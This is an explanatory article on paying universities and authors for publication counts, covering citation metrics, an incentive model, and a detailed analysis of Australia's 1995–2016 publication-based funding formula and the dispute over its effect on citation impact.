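# Paying for Publication Counts: What Happens to the Volume and Impact of Research

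## How papers came to earn money, and how volume and impact are measured

After the Second World War, public universities in Europe received most of their money as a single block grant, and governments set its size largely by what each university had received before. From the 1980s, governments began to share out part of this money according to measured research results, a practice usually called performance-based research funding. Published papers are among the easiest results to measure, and several countries have written paper counts into their funding formulas. Elsewhere, authors themselves receive a cash bonus for each paper. Both practices raise the question of whether paying for papers produces more knowledge or only more papers.

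The United Kingdom was an early example. Its Research Assessment Exercise of 1986 used peer review to judge university departments and distributed national funds according to the results. Quan, Chen and Shu recount in *Publish or impoverish* (2017) that monetary incentives to publish then spread to other countries, some of which began to reward individuals as well as institutions. The physics department of Nanjing University paid China's first bonuses around 1990, at 25 US dollars a paper. Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo (2019), in *Do performance-based research funding systems affect research production and impact?*, looked at 31 countries between 1996 and 2016 and found some form of performance-based funding in 18. Their definition excludes project grants because funders award those on a proposal, before the research is done.

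### Two channels of payment

A funding formula pays universities. An expert report for the European Commission divides this kind of funding system into an assessment, which rates past research, and a formula, which turns the ratings into money. Universities compete for the same money, so one university's gain is another's loss. Under an undifferentiated count, as in the Australian formula of the 1990s, every eligible paper earns the same amount, whatever its quality or journal. Papers earn more under a weighted count if they appear in higher-ranked journals or with certain publishers.

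A cash-per-paper bonus goes to the author, and its size usually depends on the journal. Turkey's research council has paid authors since 1993 and bases the amount on how often other researchers cite the journal, according to *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?* (2019). Academics also have career reasons to publish, so they may face heavy pressure to do so even in a country where papers earn neither bonuses nor departmental funding. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011) describes a study by Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan that treats promotion, tenure and salary, the main rewards in the United States and Canada, separately from those two kinds of payment.

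A funding formula may not change what any individual does. A lecturer who writes one more paper does all the extra work, while the university collects the money. Checchi and colleagues point out that the standard theory of team incentives predicts free-riding in this situation, with nobody making the extra effort unless managers or colleagues can punish those who hold back.

Universities can pass the reward down to individual staff. Woelert and McKenzie (2018), in *Follow the money?*, examined the rules that 33 of 39 eligible Australian universities used to manage individual staff performance, and found that the universities had overwhelmingly copied the main national funding indicators into those rules. This evidence does not show how far the rules changed anyone's work. Aagaard (2015), in *How incentives trickle down*, found that the national indicator in Norway was used locally even though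 little money depended on it and outside pressure to adopt it locally was weak. Status may partly explain this. Hicks (2012), in *Performance-based university research funding systems*, concluded from the literature that the powerful incentives in these systems come more from competition for prestige than from the money.

### Counting papers and citations

Most studies of these payments take their data from the Web of Science, a citation database that grew out of the Science Citation Index of the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), which is why older studies use the term "ISI papers". The database covers only some journals, over-representing English-language ones and under-representing the social sciences and humanities. A country's count can therefore rise without any additional research if its authors move from local journals to indexed ones.

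When a paper has several authors, whole counting credits each author or institution with a full paper, while fractional counting divides one paper among them. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) gives the example of a paper with five authors, each of whom gets 1 under whole counting and 0.2 under fractional counting. Adding co-authors therefore raises the sum of authors' whole counts, even if the number of papers stays the same.

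The impact of a body of papers can be measured as a total, meaning all the citations the papers receive, or as an average, meaning citations per paper. Waltman (2015), in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, gives the example of a research group whose five papers have 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0 citations, for a total of 30 and an average of 6. If the group publishes a sixth paper that receives one citation, the total rises to 31 but the average falls to about 5.2. Additional papers can easily lower the average but never the total. Two of the five original papers received 26 of the 30 citations, which shows how skewed citations are and how one or two very successful papers can move a whole group's average.

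Average citations per paper can't be compared directly across fields or years. A typical biochemistry paper receives about ten times as many citations as a typical mathematics paper, and older papers have had longer to accumulate them. Relative citation impact compares a country's or group's citations per paper with those of others or with the world average, ideally adjusting for field and year. A common version divides each paper's citations by the world average for its field and year, so a score of 1 means average. A country's score can therefore fall if papers from elsewhere receive more citations, even when its own papers receive as many as before.

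Some studies measure a paper's impact by the journal it appears in. They rank the journals in a field by citations per paper and divide the list into four equal groups, or quartiles, with quartile 1 the most cited. A journal's quartile is available on the day a paper is published, before the paper's own citations can be counted, but it reflects the journal's average paper rather than that particular one.

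### What citations capture and what they miss

Nobody can observe research quality directly, which Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, calls the fundamental problem of the subject. The nearest thing to a direct check comes from the UK's 2021 assessment, in which more than a thousand experts scored research for originality, significance and rigour. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, compared those scores with citations, adjusted for field and year, for 87,739 journal articles in 34 fields. The correlation was positive in every field, from a very weak 0.1 to a strong 0.5. No field had a citation level above which every article was excellent. Some of the mismatch may be the experts' error, since their scores are rough: each assessor had about 370 outputs to read in a year, often outside their own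 speciality.

Citations also track some aspects of quality better than others. Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) reviewed several decades of work in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*. They argued that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, but found no evidence that they reflect soundness, originality or value to society. A payment scheme could damage any of these last three qualities without affecting citation counts.

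Recent papers are especially hard to judge by their citations. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) cites an analysis of the UK's 2014 assessment in which citations correlated with expert scores at 0.382 for papers from 2008 but only 0.154 for papers from 2013. A fair before-and-after comparison therefore counts each paper's citations for the same length of time after publication, such as five years.

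Citations are most defensible as a measure at the level of a country, because averaging over thousands of papers removes much of the random noise. But averaging does not remove a bias that all the papers share. After Italy introduced citation thresholds for academic careers, its national citation indicators shifted visibly in most scientific fields. Baccini (2019), in *Working to the rule*, attributed the shift to strategic citing. Citations are therefore a safer way to judge a scheme that pays for the number of papers than one that pays for citations.

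Language models now offer an alternative to citations for measuring research quality. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) reviews evidence that ChatGPT's quality scores agree with expert judgement about as well as citations do, and better in most fields. But the scores are biased by writing style. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined 99,277 articles and found that, in many subjects, the length and linguistic complexity of the abstract were more strongly associated with high ChatGPT scores than with high expert scores. Most research on paying for papers predates these tools and uses citations to measure impact.

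### What economic theory predicts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model of work that is only partly measured. In the model, the person doing the work (the agent) divides effort among several tasks for the person paying (the principal). In one example, a factory worker paid by the piece may produce more but let quality fall if volume is easy to measure and quality is not.

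For a researcher, let *v* be the effort that goes into producing more papers and *q* the effort that goes into making them good. Both use the same hours, so the personal cost depends only on their sum, *C*(*v* + *q*), and each additional hour beyond a comfortable amount costs more than the last. The funder can measure only *v*. It pays a fixed wage *w* plus a rate *α* for each unit of *v*. Leaving aside errors of measurement, the researcher chooses *v* and *q* to maximise

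*w* + *αv* − *C*(*v* + *q*).

An extra hour spent on volume earns *α*, while an extra hour spent on quality is just as tiring and earns nothing. For any *α* above zero, the researcher therefore sets *q* to zero and works on volume until another hour would be too tiring to be worth *α*.

When *α* is zero, the outcome is quite different, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point. Suppose that point is 40 hours a week and *C* = ½(*v* + *q* − 40)². On a fixed wage, the researcher works 40 hours and divides them however the funder asks, perhaps 15 on volume and 25 on quality. At a rate of *α* = 5, the researcher works 45 hours, all of them on volume. The funder gets five more hours of work in total but loses the hours spent on quality, which it could not observe. If papers written without any care are worthless to the funder, the fixed wage is better than any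 positive rate.

That result is extreme because nothing in the model so far rewards quality. Academics also respond to prestige, curiosity and the opinion of their peers, as Checchi and colleagues note. Let *R*(*q*) be the value that a researcher places on the reputation that good work brings, rising with *q* but at a diminishing rate. (Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same device for a contractor who owns the equipment and so cares about its upkeep.) The researcher now maximises *w* + *αv* + *R*(*q*) − *C*(*v* + *q*), and if both kinds of effort are positive the best choice satisfies

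*R*′(*q*) = *α* = *C*′(*v* + *q*),

where the primes denote the gain or cost from one more hour. A higher *α* requires a higher *R*′(*q*), and since returns to reputation diminish, that means a lower *q*. Effort on quality shrinks without disappearing.

Even this milder prediction assumes that the two tasks compete for the same hours. If work on one made the other easier, for example because writing many papers taught people to write good ones, a payment for volume could raise both volume and quality. The prediction is also less definite for weighted counts. Checchi and colleagues model a reward for the number of papers multiplied by the average standing of the journals. The reward depends only on this product, so the model predicts more research effort but not whether it goes into more papers or papers in higher-standing journals.

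### Dilution and diversion

Average impact can fall in two ways. In dilution, researchers add weak papers and the good ones remain as good as before. In diversion, researchers take effort away from the good papers to write the additional ones, so the good ones become worse or never appear. The model above predicts diversion. Dilution requires only that researchers have some spare time or results that nobody had thought worth publishing.

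Waltman's example of a research group with five papers can illustrate both dilution and diversion. Suppose a payment leads the group to publish five more papers, each of which gets one citation. Under dilution, the original five papers keep their citations, while under diversion, the two most cited get 8 and 6 citations instead of 14 and 12.

| | Before payment | Dilution | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
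| Papers | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Total citations | 30 | 35 | 23 |
| Citations per paper | 6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Papers with ten or more citations | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Citations per paper fall in both cases, so a fall in average impact does not prove that good research has suffered. Total citations are more informative, but enough weak papers can hide a loss. With twenty additional papers instead of five, the total in the diversion column would be 38 citations, more than before the payment. The number of highly cited papers is a better test than the total. It is also better than their share of all papers, which dilution alone halves here, from two in five to two in ten.

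The difference matters a great deal to a funder, because dilution uses up money and the time of reviewers and readers, while diversion deprives the public of research it would otherwise have had.

### What a study has to show

The effect of paying for papers is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the payment. Researchers cannot observe the second outcome, so they estimate it from a comparison group. No government has assigned these payments to universities by lottery to learn their effect, so the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a policy change that researchers did not arrange affects some people and not others, and the two groups can be compared.

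Suppose output rises from 1.0 to 1.5 papers per academic in a country that starts paying for publications, and from 1.0 to 1.3 in a similar country that does not. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 papers per academic, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 0.5 to the policy. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that output in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers usually check by comparing trends from before the policy. Checchi and colleagues defend the assumption for whole countries by arguing that research is international and subject to common shocks. But governments often change recruitment rules or research budgets at about the same time as the funding formula, and comparison with a country that made none of these changes cannot separate their effects.

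Researchers outside the scheme in the same country, such as those in hospitals or government laboratories, share more of the national background. But they do different work, and their budgets may change differently.

Researchers also need a credible date for the policy change. Universities may act on a policy when the government announces it, when the first money arrives, or years later when they rewrite their promotion rules. A paper can then take years to go from idea to print. Checchi and colleagues used the year new funding rules came in or, where they could, the year a national evaluation agency was founded. They acknowledged the limits of using a single date, especially for a country like Australia that changed its policy several times. If the date is off by a few years, growth that began before the policy can look like its result.

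## Australia: funding universities by the number of papers

Australia's formula is the best-known case of an undifferentiated count. Between 1995 and 2016, the government distributed part of its research funding according to how many publications each university had produced. Linda Butler of the Australian National University, who specializes in the statistical study of publications, provided the original evidence on the formula's effects. She found that the universities' output grew fastest in the least-cited journals.

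### How publications entered the formula

The Australian government funds university research through project grants and a block grant. Two research councils award the project grants, usually for three years, after peer review. The block grant covers universities' running costs, and in the 1990s about 5% of it was for research and research training. According to Butler's *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (2004), a formula divided that 5% among the universities from the start of the decade, at first based only on their external research earnings.

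Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, first to the Australian Vice-Chancellors' Committee, which represented them, and later to the education department. In 1995 the government added publications and the number of students taking higher degrees to the funding formula. In 1996 publications had a weight of 12.5% in the main scheme, the Research Quantum, and about 5% in two smaller schemes that paid for postgraduate awards. By 2000 their weight in the Research Quantum had fallen to 10%. Research income had a much larger weight, 82.5% in 1996 and 80% in 2000.

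Officials also had to decide what counted as a publication. The 1993 collection covered eight types and the 1994 collection covered 22. After auditing a sample of the universities' 1994 lists, officials kept only four: books, book chapters, refereed journal articles and refereed conference papers. A book counted as five units and each of the others as one. A university earned the same amount for an article in *Nature* as for one in a little-known refereed journal.

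The audit rules favoured journals in the ISI indexes. Auditors accepted all of these as peer-reviewed, but universities had to supply proof for any other journal. An indexed journal was therefore the safest choice for a university that wanted a paper to count.

### What one publication was worth

The government decided how much money to tie to publications in a given year and divided it among universities in proportion to their publication units. The value of one unit was therefore that money divided by the country's total number of units, rather than a price set by the government. Butler calculated this value for three funding years.

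| Funding year | Money tied to publications (A$ million) | Publication units | Value of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 32.1 | 42,259 | A$761 |
| 2000 | 26.6 | 24,390 | A$1,089 |
| 2002 | 88.9 | 26,877 | A$3,307 |

The value of each unit rose between 1996 and 2000 even though the pool shrank, because the cut from 22 types of publication to four removed many units from the count. The second rise came from a reform in 2001 that nearly trebled the research money distributed by formula. In 2002 publications had a weight of 10% in three schemes worth A$271.3 million, A$102.0 million and A$515.6 million, which gives the A$88.9 million in the table. All of this was existing money that the government had previously distributed by other methods.

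Each university had a reason to publish more, but the number of papers did not affect the size of the pool they shared. Suppose a university had 1,000 of the 24,390 units in the 2000 round and so received about A$1,089,000. If it alone added 100 units, its payment would rise by about A$104,000, and the other universities together would lose the same amount. If every university increased its output by a tenth, no payment would change, and the value of a unit would fall to about A$990.

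The publication count had a weight of about 10% in the formula that divided about 5% of the block grant, so it determined roughly 0.5% of that grant, a small sum compared with a university's budget. The money also arrived late. The 1996 payments rewarded publications from 1993 and 1994, before the count had entered the formula. The delay was similar two decades later. The Department of Education and Training's *Review of Research Policy and Funding Arrangements* (2015) calculated that an improvement in performance took three years to affect a university's funding in full.

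An academic could face a much stronger incentive than these figures suggest. Butler (2003), in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, reported that many universities passed the money back to the departments, or even the individuals, whose work had earned it. A thousand dollars means little to a university but may pay for a researcher's trip to a conference. Consistent with this, Woelert and McKenzie later found that Australian universities copied the national indicators into their own rules for managing staff.

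### Where the additional papers appeared

In her 2004 chapter, Butler used the Science Citation Index to identify the journals that published the universities' papers. She sorted the journals into quartiles separately for a series of five-year windows, from 1981–85 to 1996–2000, so a journal could change quartile from one window to the next. She counted only the citations that papers received within the window. For each quartile, she calculated the Australian universities' share of the world's papers.

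Universities' shares barely moved until 1989–93, except for a rise in quartile 3. Universities started reporting their publications in 1993. By 1996–2000 their share had risen by 28% in quartile 1, 15% in quartile 2 and 55% in quartile 3, and had doubled in quartile 4. The table also gives her results for separate fields.

| Percentage change in Australian universities' share of world papers | Quartile 1 (most cited) | Quartile 2 | Quartile 3 | Quartile 4 |
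|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All sciences, 1981–85 to 1988–92** | −2 | −8 | +22 | −4 |
| **All sciences, 1989–93 to 1996–2000** | +28 | +15 | +55 | +100 |
| Mathematical sciences, later period | +1 | +43 | +34 | +77 |
| Physical sciences, later period | +42 | +63 | +18 | +85 |
| Chemical sciences, later period | +24 | −17 | +124 | +137 |
| Earth sciences, later period | +4 | +28 | +31 | +88 |
| Biological sciences, later period | +18 | +25 | +27 | +74 |
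| Engineering and technology, later period | +37 | +42 | +75 | +117 |
| Agricultural, veterinary and environmental sciences, later period | +14 | +48 | +52 | +144 |
| Medical and health sciences, later period | +22 | +18 | +84 | +82 |
| Social sciences, later period | +13 | +63 | +28 | +65 |

Butler's publication data stop in 2000, before the reform that raised the value of a unit to A$3,307. Universities were earning roughly A$760 to A$1,090 per paper during the growth she measured.

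### A worked example: more citations, lower average

A hypothetical example illustrates how this kind of growth affects total and average impact. A country's universities publish 25 papers in each quartile, and each paper receives 8, 4, 2 or 1 citations depending on its quartile. The number of papers in each quartile then grows at Butler's rates, while the citations per paper in each quartile stay the same.

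| | Citations per paper | Papers before | Papers after | Citations before | Citations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile 1 | 8 | 25 | 32 | 200 | 256 |
| Quartile 2 | 4 | 25 | 28.75 | 100 | 115 |
| Quartile 3 | 2 | 25 | 38.75 | 50 | 77.5 |
| Quartile 4 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| All | | 100 | 149.5 | 375 | 498.5 |

Total citations rise by about 33%, while citations per paper fall by about 11%, from 3.75 to 3.33. The country publishes seven more papers in the most-cited journals than before, but the share of its papers in those journals falls from 25% to 21%.

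Butler's rates describe shares of world papers, so applying them to paper counts is accurate only if the rest of the world's output stayed the same, and it grew. The Australian universities' own count rose by 59%, from 37,721 papers in 1988–92 to 60,014 in 1996–2000, but part of that increase only kept pace with growth in the database. Starting the example with equal numbers of papers in the four quartiles is also a simplification.

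The example is a case of dilution only because it assumes that citations per paper stay constant in each quartile. Diversion within a quartile, where authors keep publishing in the same journals but write worse papers, does not show up in quartile data. To cancel the gain in the example, citations per paper in quartile 1 would have to fall by almost half, from 8 to about 4.1, which would bring the total back to 375.

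### Butler's checks

The timing alone does not show that the formula caused the growth, because a reform in 1988 could also have increased the number of papers. It abolished the separate status of Australia's institutes of technology and colleges of advanced education, many of which became universities or parts of them. But Butler found that most of the additional output came from the older universities, and less than a third from the new institutions.

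The number of staff, another possible cause, grew after 1993 but no faster than before. That might explain some steady growth in output, but not why output suddenly accelerated.

Butler then looked at researchers the formula did not cover, who worked in hospitals, government research agencies and the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), the national laboratory. If Australian science as a whole had been expanding, or if the database had begun to cover more Australian journals, these groups should have shown a similar change. None of them had a turning point around 1989–93. CSIRO's number of papers stayed steady, but its share of world papers declined. The hospitals' share of the top quartile had been rising since the early 1980s, and their share of the bottom quartile also increased but remained very low. Government agencies kept a fairly steady share of both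 the top and bottom quartiles.

This comparison is Butler's best check, but it is less convincing against explanations that apply only to universities. The 1988 reform created new universities and changed the competition that the older ones faced, but it did not affect the hospitals. CSIRO was under growing pressure to raise outside money, which may have held down its output. Butler also compared the trends by eye from graphs, without estimating the size of the difference or its margin of error.

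A ranking of all science journals together puts many mathematics journals near the bottom, so growth in Australian mathematics could look like a move to weaker journals. Butler therefore ranked the journals again within each field. A chemistry journal needed 3.61 citations per paper to reach the top quartile in 1996–2000, while a mathematics journal needed only 1.86. The bottom quartile still grew the most in eight of the nine fields, and in medicine it was a close second to quartile 3.

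Quartile shares within a field can also be unstable. In the physical sciences, the universities' share of quartile 3 rose by 137% between 1981–85 and 1988–92, before universities were paid for papers, while their share of quartile 4 fell by 32%. Changes this large may occur because a few journals move between quartiles, even if authors keep publishing in the same places. Butler suspected such movement in the hospital and government figures, where quartiles 2 and 3 mirrored each other. The bottom-quartile growth of the 1990s is harder to explain this way because it appeared in every field at once.

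She could not rule out that researchers had moved papers from unindexed to indexed journals. The audit rules encouraged this, and Grigg (1996), in *The Impact of Australian Science*, cited an estimate that 75% of Australian science articles appeared in ISI-indexed journals, leaving a quarter that could move. If some of those papers went to indexed journals that were easier to publish in, the formula would still have changed behaviour, but the growth in the bottom quartile would overstate the growth in research.

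Individual universities responded very differently to the same formula. Of the 28 that had at least 100 papers in 1988–92, 24 grew faster after that than they had in the 1980s. In 15 of these, growth was highest in the bottom quartile. The University of Adelaide's share of papers roughly tripled in the bottom quartile but rose by only 23% in the top one. At James Cook University, however, the top quartile grew the most, by 115%, and at Macquarie University the second quartile did. Butler attributed these differences to the fact that grant committees, promotion panels, future employers and colleagues in their discipline also judge academics, all by different standards. On this account, a national count encourages volume, but local rules and professional norms affect where the additional papers are published.

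As a last check, Butler looked for the same response abroad and pointed to Spain, where researchers published more in ISI journals after the government began paying them salary bonuses for doing so.

### The fall in citation rank

The quartile study measures the standing of journals, while Butler's better-known claim is about the citations that Australian papers received. According to Lab Online's *Australia's scientific research study* (2001), her 2001 book *Monitoring Australia's Scientific Research* showed the country's share of indexed papers rising from 2.2% to nearly 2.8% during the 1990s. Australia's relative citation impact fell from sixth place among the major publishing nations in 1988 to eleventh by 1999.

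Butler (2003) set out the argument for an academic audience in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*. Australia ranked sixth of 11 OECD countries in citation impact in 1988 and tenth by 1993, and it was still falling further behind the country in ninth place. Meanwhile, its share of world papers had grown by 25% in a decade, although observers expected financial pressure on universities to reduce output. Universities produced more than two-thirds of the country's papers, so a change in their behaviour could change the national figures.

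A country's rank can fall even if its citations don't, and when several countries are close together, a small change can move it down several places. According to Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science* (2001), the same book found that citations rose in line with publications during the 1990s but did not make up for the decline of the late 1980s.

Butler's explanation varied between publications. In the 2003 article she tested several methodological and contextual explanations and compared two universities that had adopted different research management strategies in the late 1980s. She concluded that the driving force appeared to be a growing culture of evaluation, in which money was distributed to and within universities on the basis of publication counts. In the 2004 chapter she was more specific, and attributed the growth in output and its distribution across the quartiles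 directly to the government's formulas. The broader explanation fits the dates better, because the fall to tenth place was complete two years before publications entered the formula. In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected her main conclusions.

Some of Butler's contemporaries argued from the same data that the many additional papers in low-impact journals did not matter much, since Australia's presence in high-impact journals had grown too. Butler conceded that this might be true. Her main objection was that the government had designed the formula to distribute money according to the quality of research, which a count of publications does not measure. This is a good argument against using the count to decide which universities deserve money, but it does not show that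 the count made Australian research worse. Someone who cares only about the amount of good research could accept all her quartile figures and still think the policy had done some good, provided the additional weak papers did not take too much effort to write, review and read.

### Why the universities kept the count

Ministers had already judged the publication count more harshly than the data required. In June 1999 the education minister, David Kemp, issued a discussion paper on university research that listed complaints about the count, including unreliable information from universities and the cost of collecting it. The paper said the count had probably "stimulated an increased volume of publication at the expense of quality", and proposed dropping it from future formulas.

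Many universities stood to lose from this. Publications determined 10% of the Research Quantum, but more than half of the universities received over 10% of their allocation through them. Five received over 20% this way, and one other received over 40%. These were mostly smaller institutions with little research income, which depended on publications because they couldn't compete on the rest of the formula. The older research-intensive universities received about 10% or less through publications. The Vice-Chancellors' Committee, which spoke for all 36 institutions in the scheme, told the government that publications were the only quality measure that could work across the sector.

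The government gave way. In *Knowledge and innovation*, Kemp (1999) announced major changes to research funding that December but dropped the proposal to remove publications from the funding formula. Under the reform that followed, a paper was worth about three times as much to a university by 2002 as it had been in 2000.

Another government review, begun in 2002, asked universities whether to remove the publication count or add a measure of quality to it. Most wanted to keep it. Some liked the idea of a quality measure, but few knew of any beyond journal impact factors and raw citation totals. Central Queensland University complained that it spent more on collecting and verifying its publications than it earned from them. O'Neill (2002) reported in *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can* that Butler herself warned that a hasty change, particularly removing the count, could create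 problems just as serious.

### The end of the count

Publications remained in the formula for another fourteen years. The department's 2015 review found that they still had a 10% weight in four schemes, which together distributed about A$1.33 billion that year, so about A$133 million depended on publication counts. The government had begun to use ratings from a national assessment of research quality in 2010, but only to make modest adjustments to a separate scheme, and the formula still treated all journals alike.

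The review, led by former senior civil servant Ian Watt, recommended removing publications from the formula altogether. Its reasons had little to do with Butler's. It called publications a very important measure of academic productivity, but argued that promotion rules and global university rankings already gave academics much stronger reasons to publish than the formula did. It also said publications were a poor measure of how well a university trained research students, which was the purpose of three of the four schemes. If Watt was right that the incentive was weak in 2015, the formula is less likely to have been the main cause of a surge in papers in the 1990s, when each paper earned less. But promotion rules may have rewarded volume partly because the formula had done so for twenty years.

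Campus Morning Mail's *Plus the feds specify what they want researched* (2015) reported that one group of universities, the IRU, feared the recommendation to drop publications might harm the humanities and social sciences.

The government announced the change on 7 December 2015, and it took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the Department of Education and Training's *New research block grant data requirements* (2017). The old counts lost their influence gradually. The Australian Government's *Turnbull Government response* set out that the new formula for research training would apply to a further quarter of the money each year from 2017 to 2020, and the rest would follow the previous year's allocations. For research support, no university could receive less than 95% of its previous year's funding during the first four years. A university that had published heavily before the change could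 therefore still benefit from those publications for several years.

Australia has not gone back to counting papers. The 2026 formula in the Department of Education's *Calculating Research Block Grants* uses only research income and the number of research students who complete their degrees.

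## Did Australia's citation impact fall because of the formula?

Butler's findings became the standard warning against paying universities by the number of papers. *A comparison of the Australian and Norwegian publication-based funding models* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016) called it well known that Australia's output had risen, mostly in lower-impact journals, and that the country's overall citation impact had dropped as a result. In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström rejected this account in the *Journal of Informetrics*, which published their article with comments from Butler and five other specialists.

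The dispute conflates three claims that need separate evidence: that universities published more papers, that the additional papers went mainly to less-cited journals, and that the formula lowered Australia's relative citation impact. The third could be false even if the first two are true.

### The re-analysis and the replies

Van den Besselaar and colleagues reconstructed Butler's original data and extended her analysis with longer time series than she had in the early 2000s. They concluded that the longer series contradicted her claim that output rose while impact fell, and that even the reconstructed data offered little evidence for it. They argued that Australia increased both its share of the world's research and the quality of that research after it introduced evaluation and performance-based funding. They added that if paying for output affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

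Part of the disagreement comes from the word "impact". Van den Besselaar and colleagues describe Butler as claiming that Australia's total impact fell compared with other countries, but her ranking used relative citation impact, which is an average. Australia's share of papers grew by 25%, so its share of citations would also have grown unless its citations per paper fell by more than 20% relative to the rest of the world. Butler's findings are therefore compatible with a rise in total impact, but not with a rise in average impact over the same years. *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior by the subjects* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa, 2018) reports that the re-analysis by Van den Besselaar and colleagues did find an increase in impact per publication after the funding system began.

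Purnell (2019) summarises the argument over dates in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*. Butler's critics, who had more years of data and measured the impact of individual articles, thought she had drawn her conclusions before the policy could have had its effect. Butler replied that universities knew about the changes and were responding well before the government formally introduced them. She also objected that her critics treated a paper in a low-impact journal as a low-quality paper, which she had not done. She pointed out that Australian academics had also published more in high-impact journals, though the increase there was slower.

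Other commentators doubted that this kind of evidence could settle the question. *Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?*, an introduction to research on science policy, lists the comments by Jochen Gläser and by Kaare Aagaard and Jesper Schneider among works that question whether current methods can establish causes at all. Gläser had made a related argument with Grit Laudel the year before. Traag explains that a convincing study has to trace a policy from the national rules down to the behaviour of individual researchers, and from there back up to the national figures. National statistics cover only the first and last of these steps. For Australia, Woelert and McKenzie's work on staff rules covers only part of what happens in between.

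Ben Martin compared the two conclusions in a comment, *When social scientists disagree* (2017), and asked why they differed. Diana Hicks also commented, and van den Besselaar and colleagues published a response to all the comments.

### The growth in volume

Both sides accept that Australia's share of world output rose. *The changing research funding regime in Australia and academic productivity*, an article from Curtin University, compared Australia's publications with those of the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Australia outperformed both, and its lead had widened since those countries reformed their own research funding. A worldwide boom in publishing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

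The timing fits the start of reporting in 1993 better than the change to the formula in 1995. Butler measured output in overlapping five-year windows, and the universities' share of world papers began to climb after the 1989–93 window. The next window, 1990–94, contains no papers from 1995 or later, so any rise in that window must have come before publications entered the formula.

Butler's point about early responses is most persuasive here. The first payments, in 1996, rewarded papers from 1993 and 1994, so a university that expected the government to pay for publications had a good reason to lengthen its list. Writing up a finished study or dividing one manuscript into two can take months rather than years. Universities may also have published more because they now had to report their output every year, whether or not they expected money for it. The data cannot separate these two motives,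 and a government that introduces a payment nearly always introduces the reporting as well.

Overlapping windows also make it hard to tell when output changed. If output had jumped in 1993 and stayed at its new level, Butler's graph would still show a gradual climb, beginning with the 1989–93 window, which contains one year of higher output, and ending with 1993–97, which contains five.

The claim about volume still holds despite the dispute. The hospitals and government laboratories that Butler used for comparison had no similar turning point, so the cause was probably specific to universities. The reporting and funding rules are the obvious candidates, though it is unknown how many of the additional papers they account for.

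### The shift to less-cited journals

Butler's quartile figures, which show the fastest growth in the least-cited journals, also largely hold up. They are compatible with the re-analysis's main conclusions about output, quality and total impact.

Both sides could be right about this, as the earlier worked example shows. In that example, the shift in journals lowered citations per paper by about 11%, assuming papers in each quartile were cited as often as before. If papers in every quartile had instead received about 12% more citations, the average would have returned to its old level. A country can therefore move towards less-cited journals while its average citations per paper stay level or even rise.

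Economics and business gives an idea of how large the gap between volume and impact could become. *Australian research output in Economics & Business* (2017) describes a study begun in 2004 with a database of the world's most-cited universities. Australia ranked fourth in the field by number of papers but nineteenth by impact. A ranking at a single date doesn't show whether the gap had grown, however, and business schools had reasons other than the formula to expand.

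The 2017 debate did not rule out that some of the growth in the bottom quartile came from papers that academics would previously have published in unindexed journals. There is good evidence that the mix of indexed papers shifted, but this is different from academics beginning to write weaker papers. Butler's reply indicates that she did not mean to claim that they had.

### When relative impact fell

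Comparing the dates of the policy changes with the dates of the changes in rank reveals a serious problem with the third claim.

| Year | Funding policy | Australia's citation rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Major reform of higher education | Sixth of 11 OECD countries |
| Early 1990s | Formula uses external research earnings only | Falling |
| 1993 | Universities begin to report publications | Tenth of 11 |
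| 1995 | Publications enter the formula | |
| 1996 | First payments, for papers from 1993 and 1994 | |
| 1999 | | Eleventh among the major publishing nations |
| 2001 | Reform nearly trebles the money distributed by formula | |

Australia lost four places in the five years before 1993. The fall was public knowledge before the formula could have had any effect. Grigg notes that Paul Bourke and Butler herself reported it in 1993 in *A crisis for Australian science?*, a study of citations from 1985 to 1992. They found that the country's share of world citations had been declining in many fields since the mid to late 1980s.

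For the publication formula to explain a fall that began around 1988, universities would have had to change their behaviour about five years before anyone collected their publication lists and seven years before the formula rewarded them. The papers used for the 1993 ranking appeared in 1993 at the latest, and most of the research for them was done earlier. In the meantime, the government introduced a different formula that rewarded only external earnings, which gave universities a reason to apply for grants rather than write more papers.

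If universities had responded early, by trying to publish more papers in the late 1980s, their share of world papers should also have started to rise then, particularly in journals that were easier to get into. Butler's figures show almost no such rise before 1989–93, except in quartile 3.

Applying Butler's changes for each period to the earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much the mix of journals could have mattered.

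| | Papers after the change | Citations after the change | Citations per paper | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 375 | 3.75 | |
| With Butler's changes for 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 102 | 373 | 3.66 | −2.5% |
| With Butler's changes for 1989–93 to 1996–2000 | 149.5 | 498.5 | 3.33 | −11% |

Most of the fall in rank happened while the mix of journals was barely changing. The large shift in journals came later, when, according to Lab Online's account of Butler's 2001 book, the citation rate was rising in line with publications. This timing is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, even though the starting numbers are invented and the windows do not exactly match the years of the ranking.

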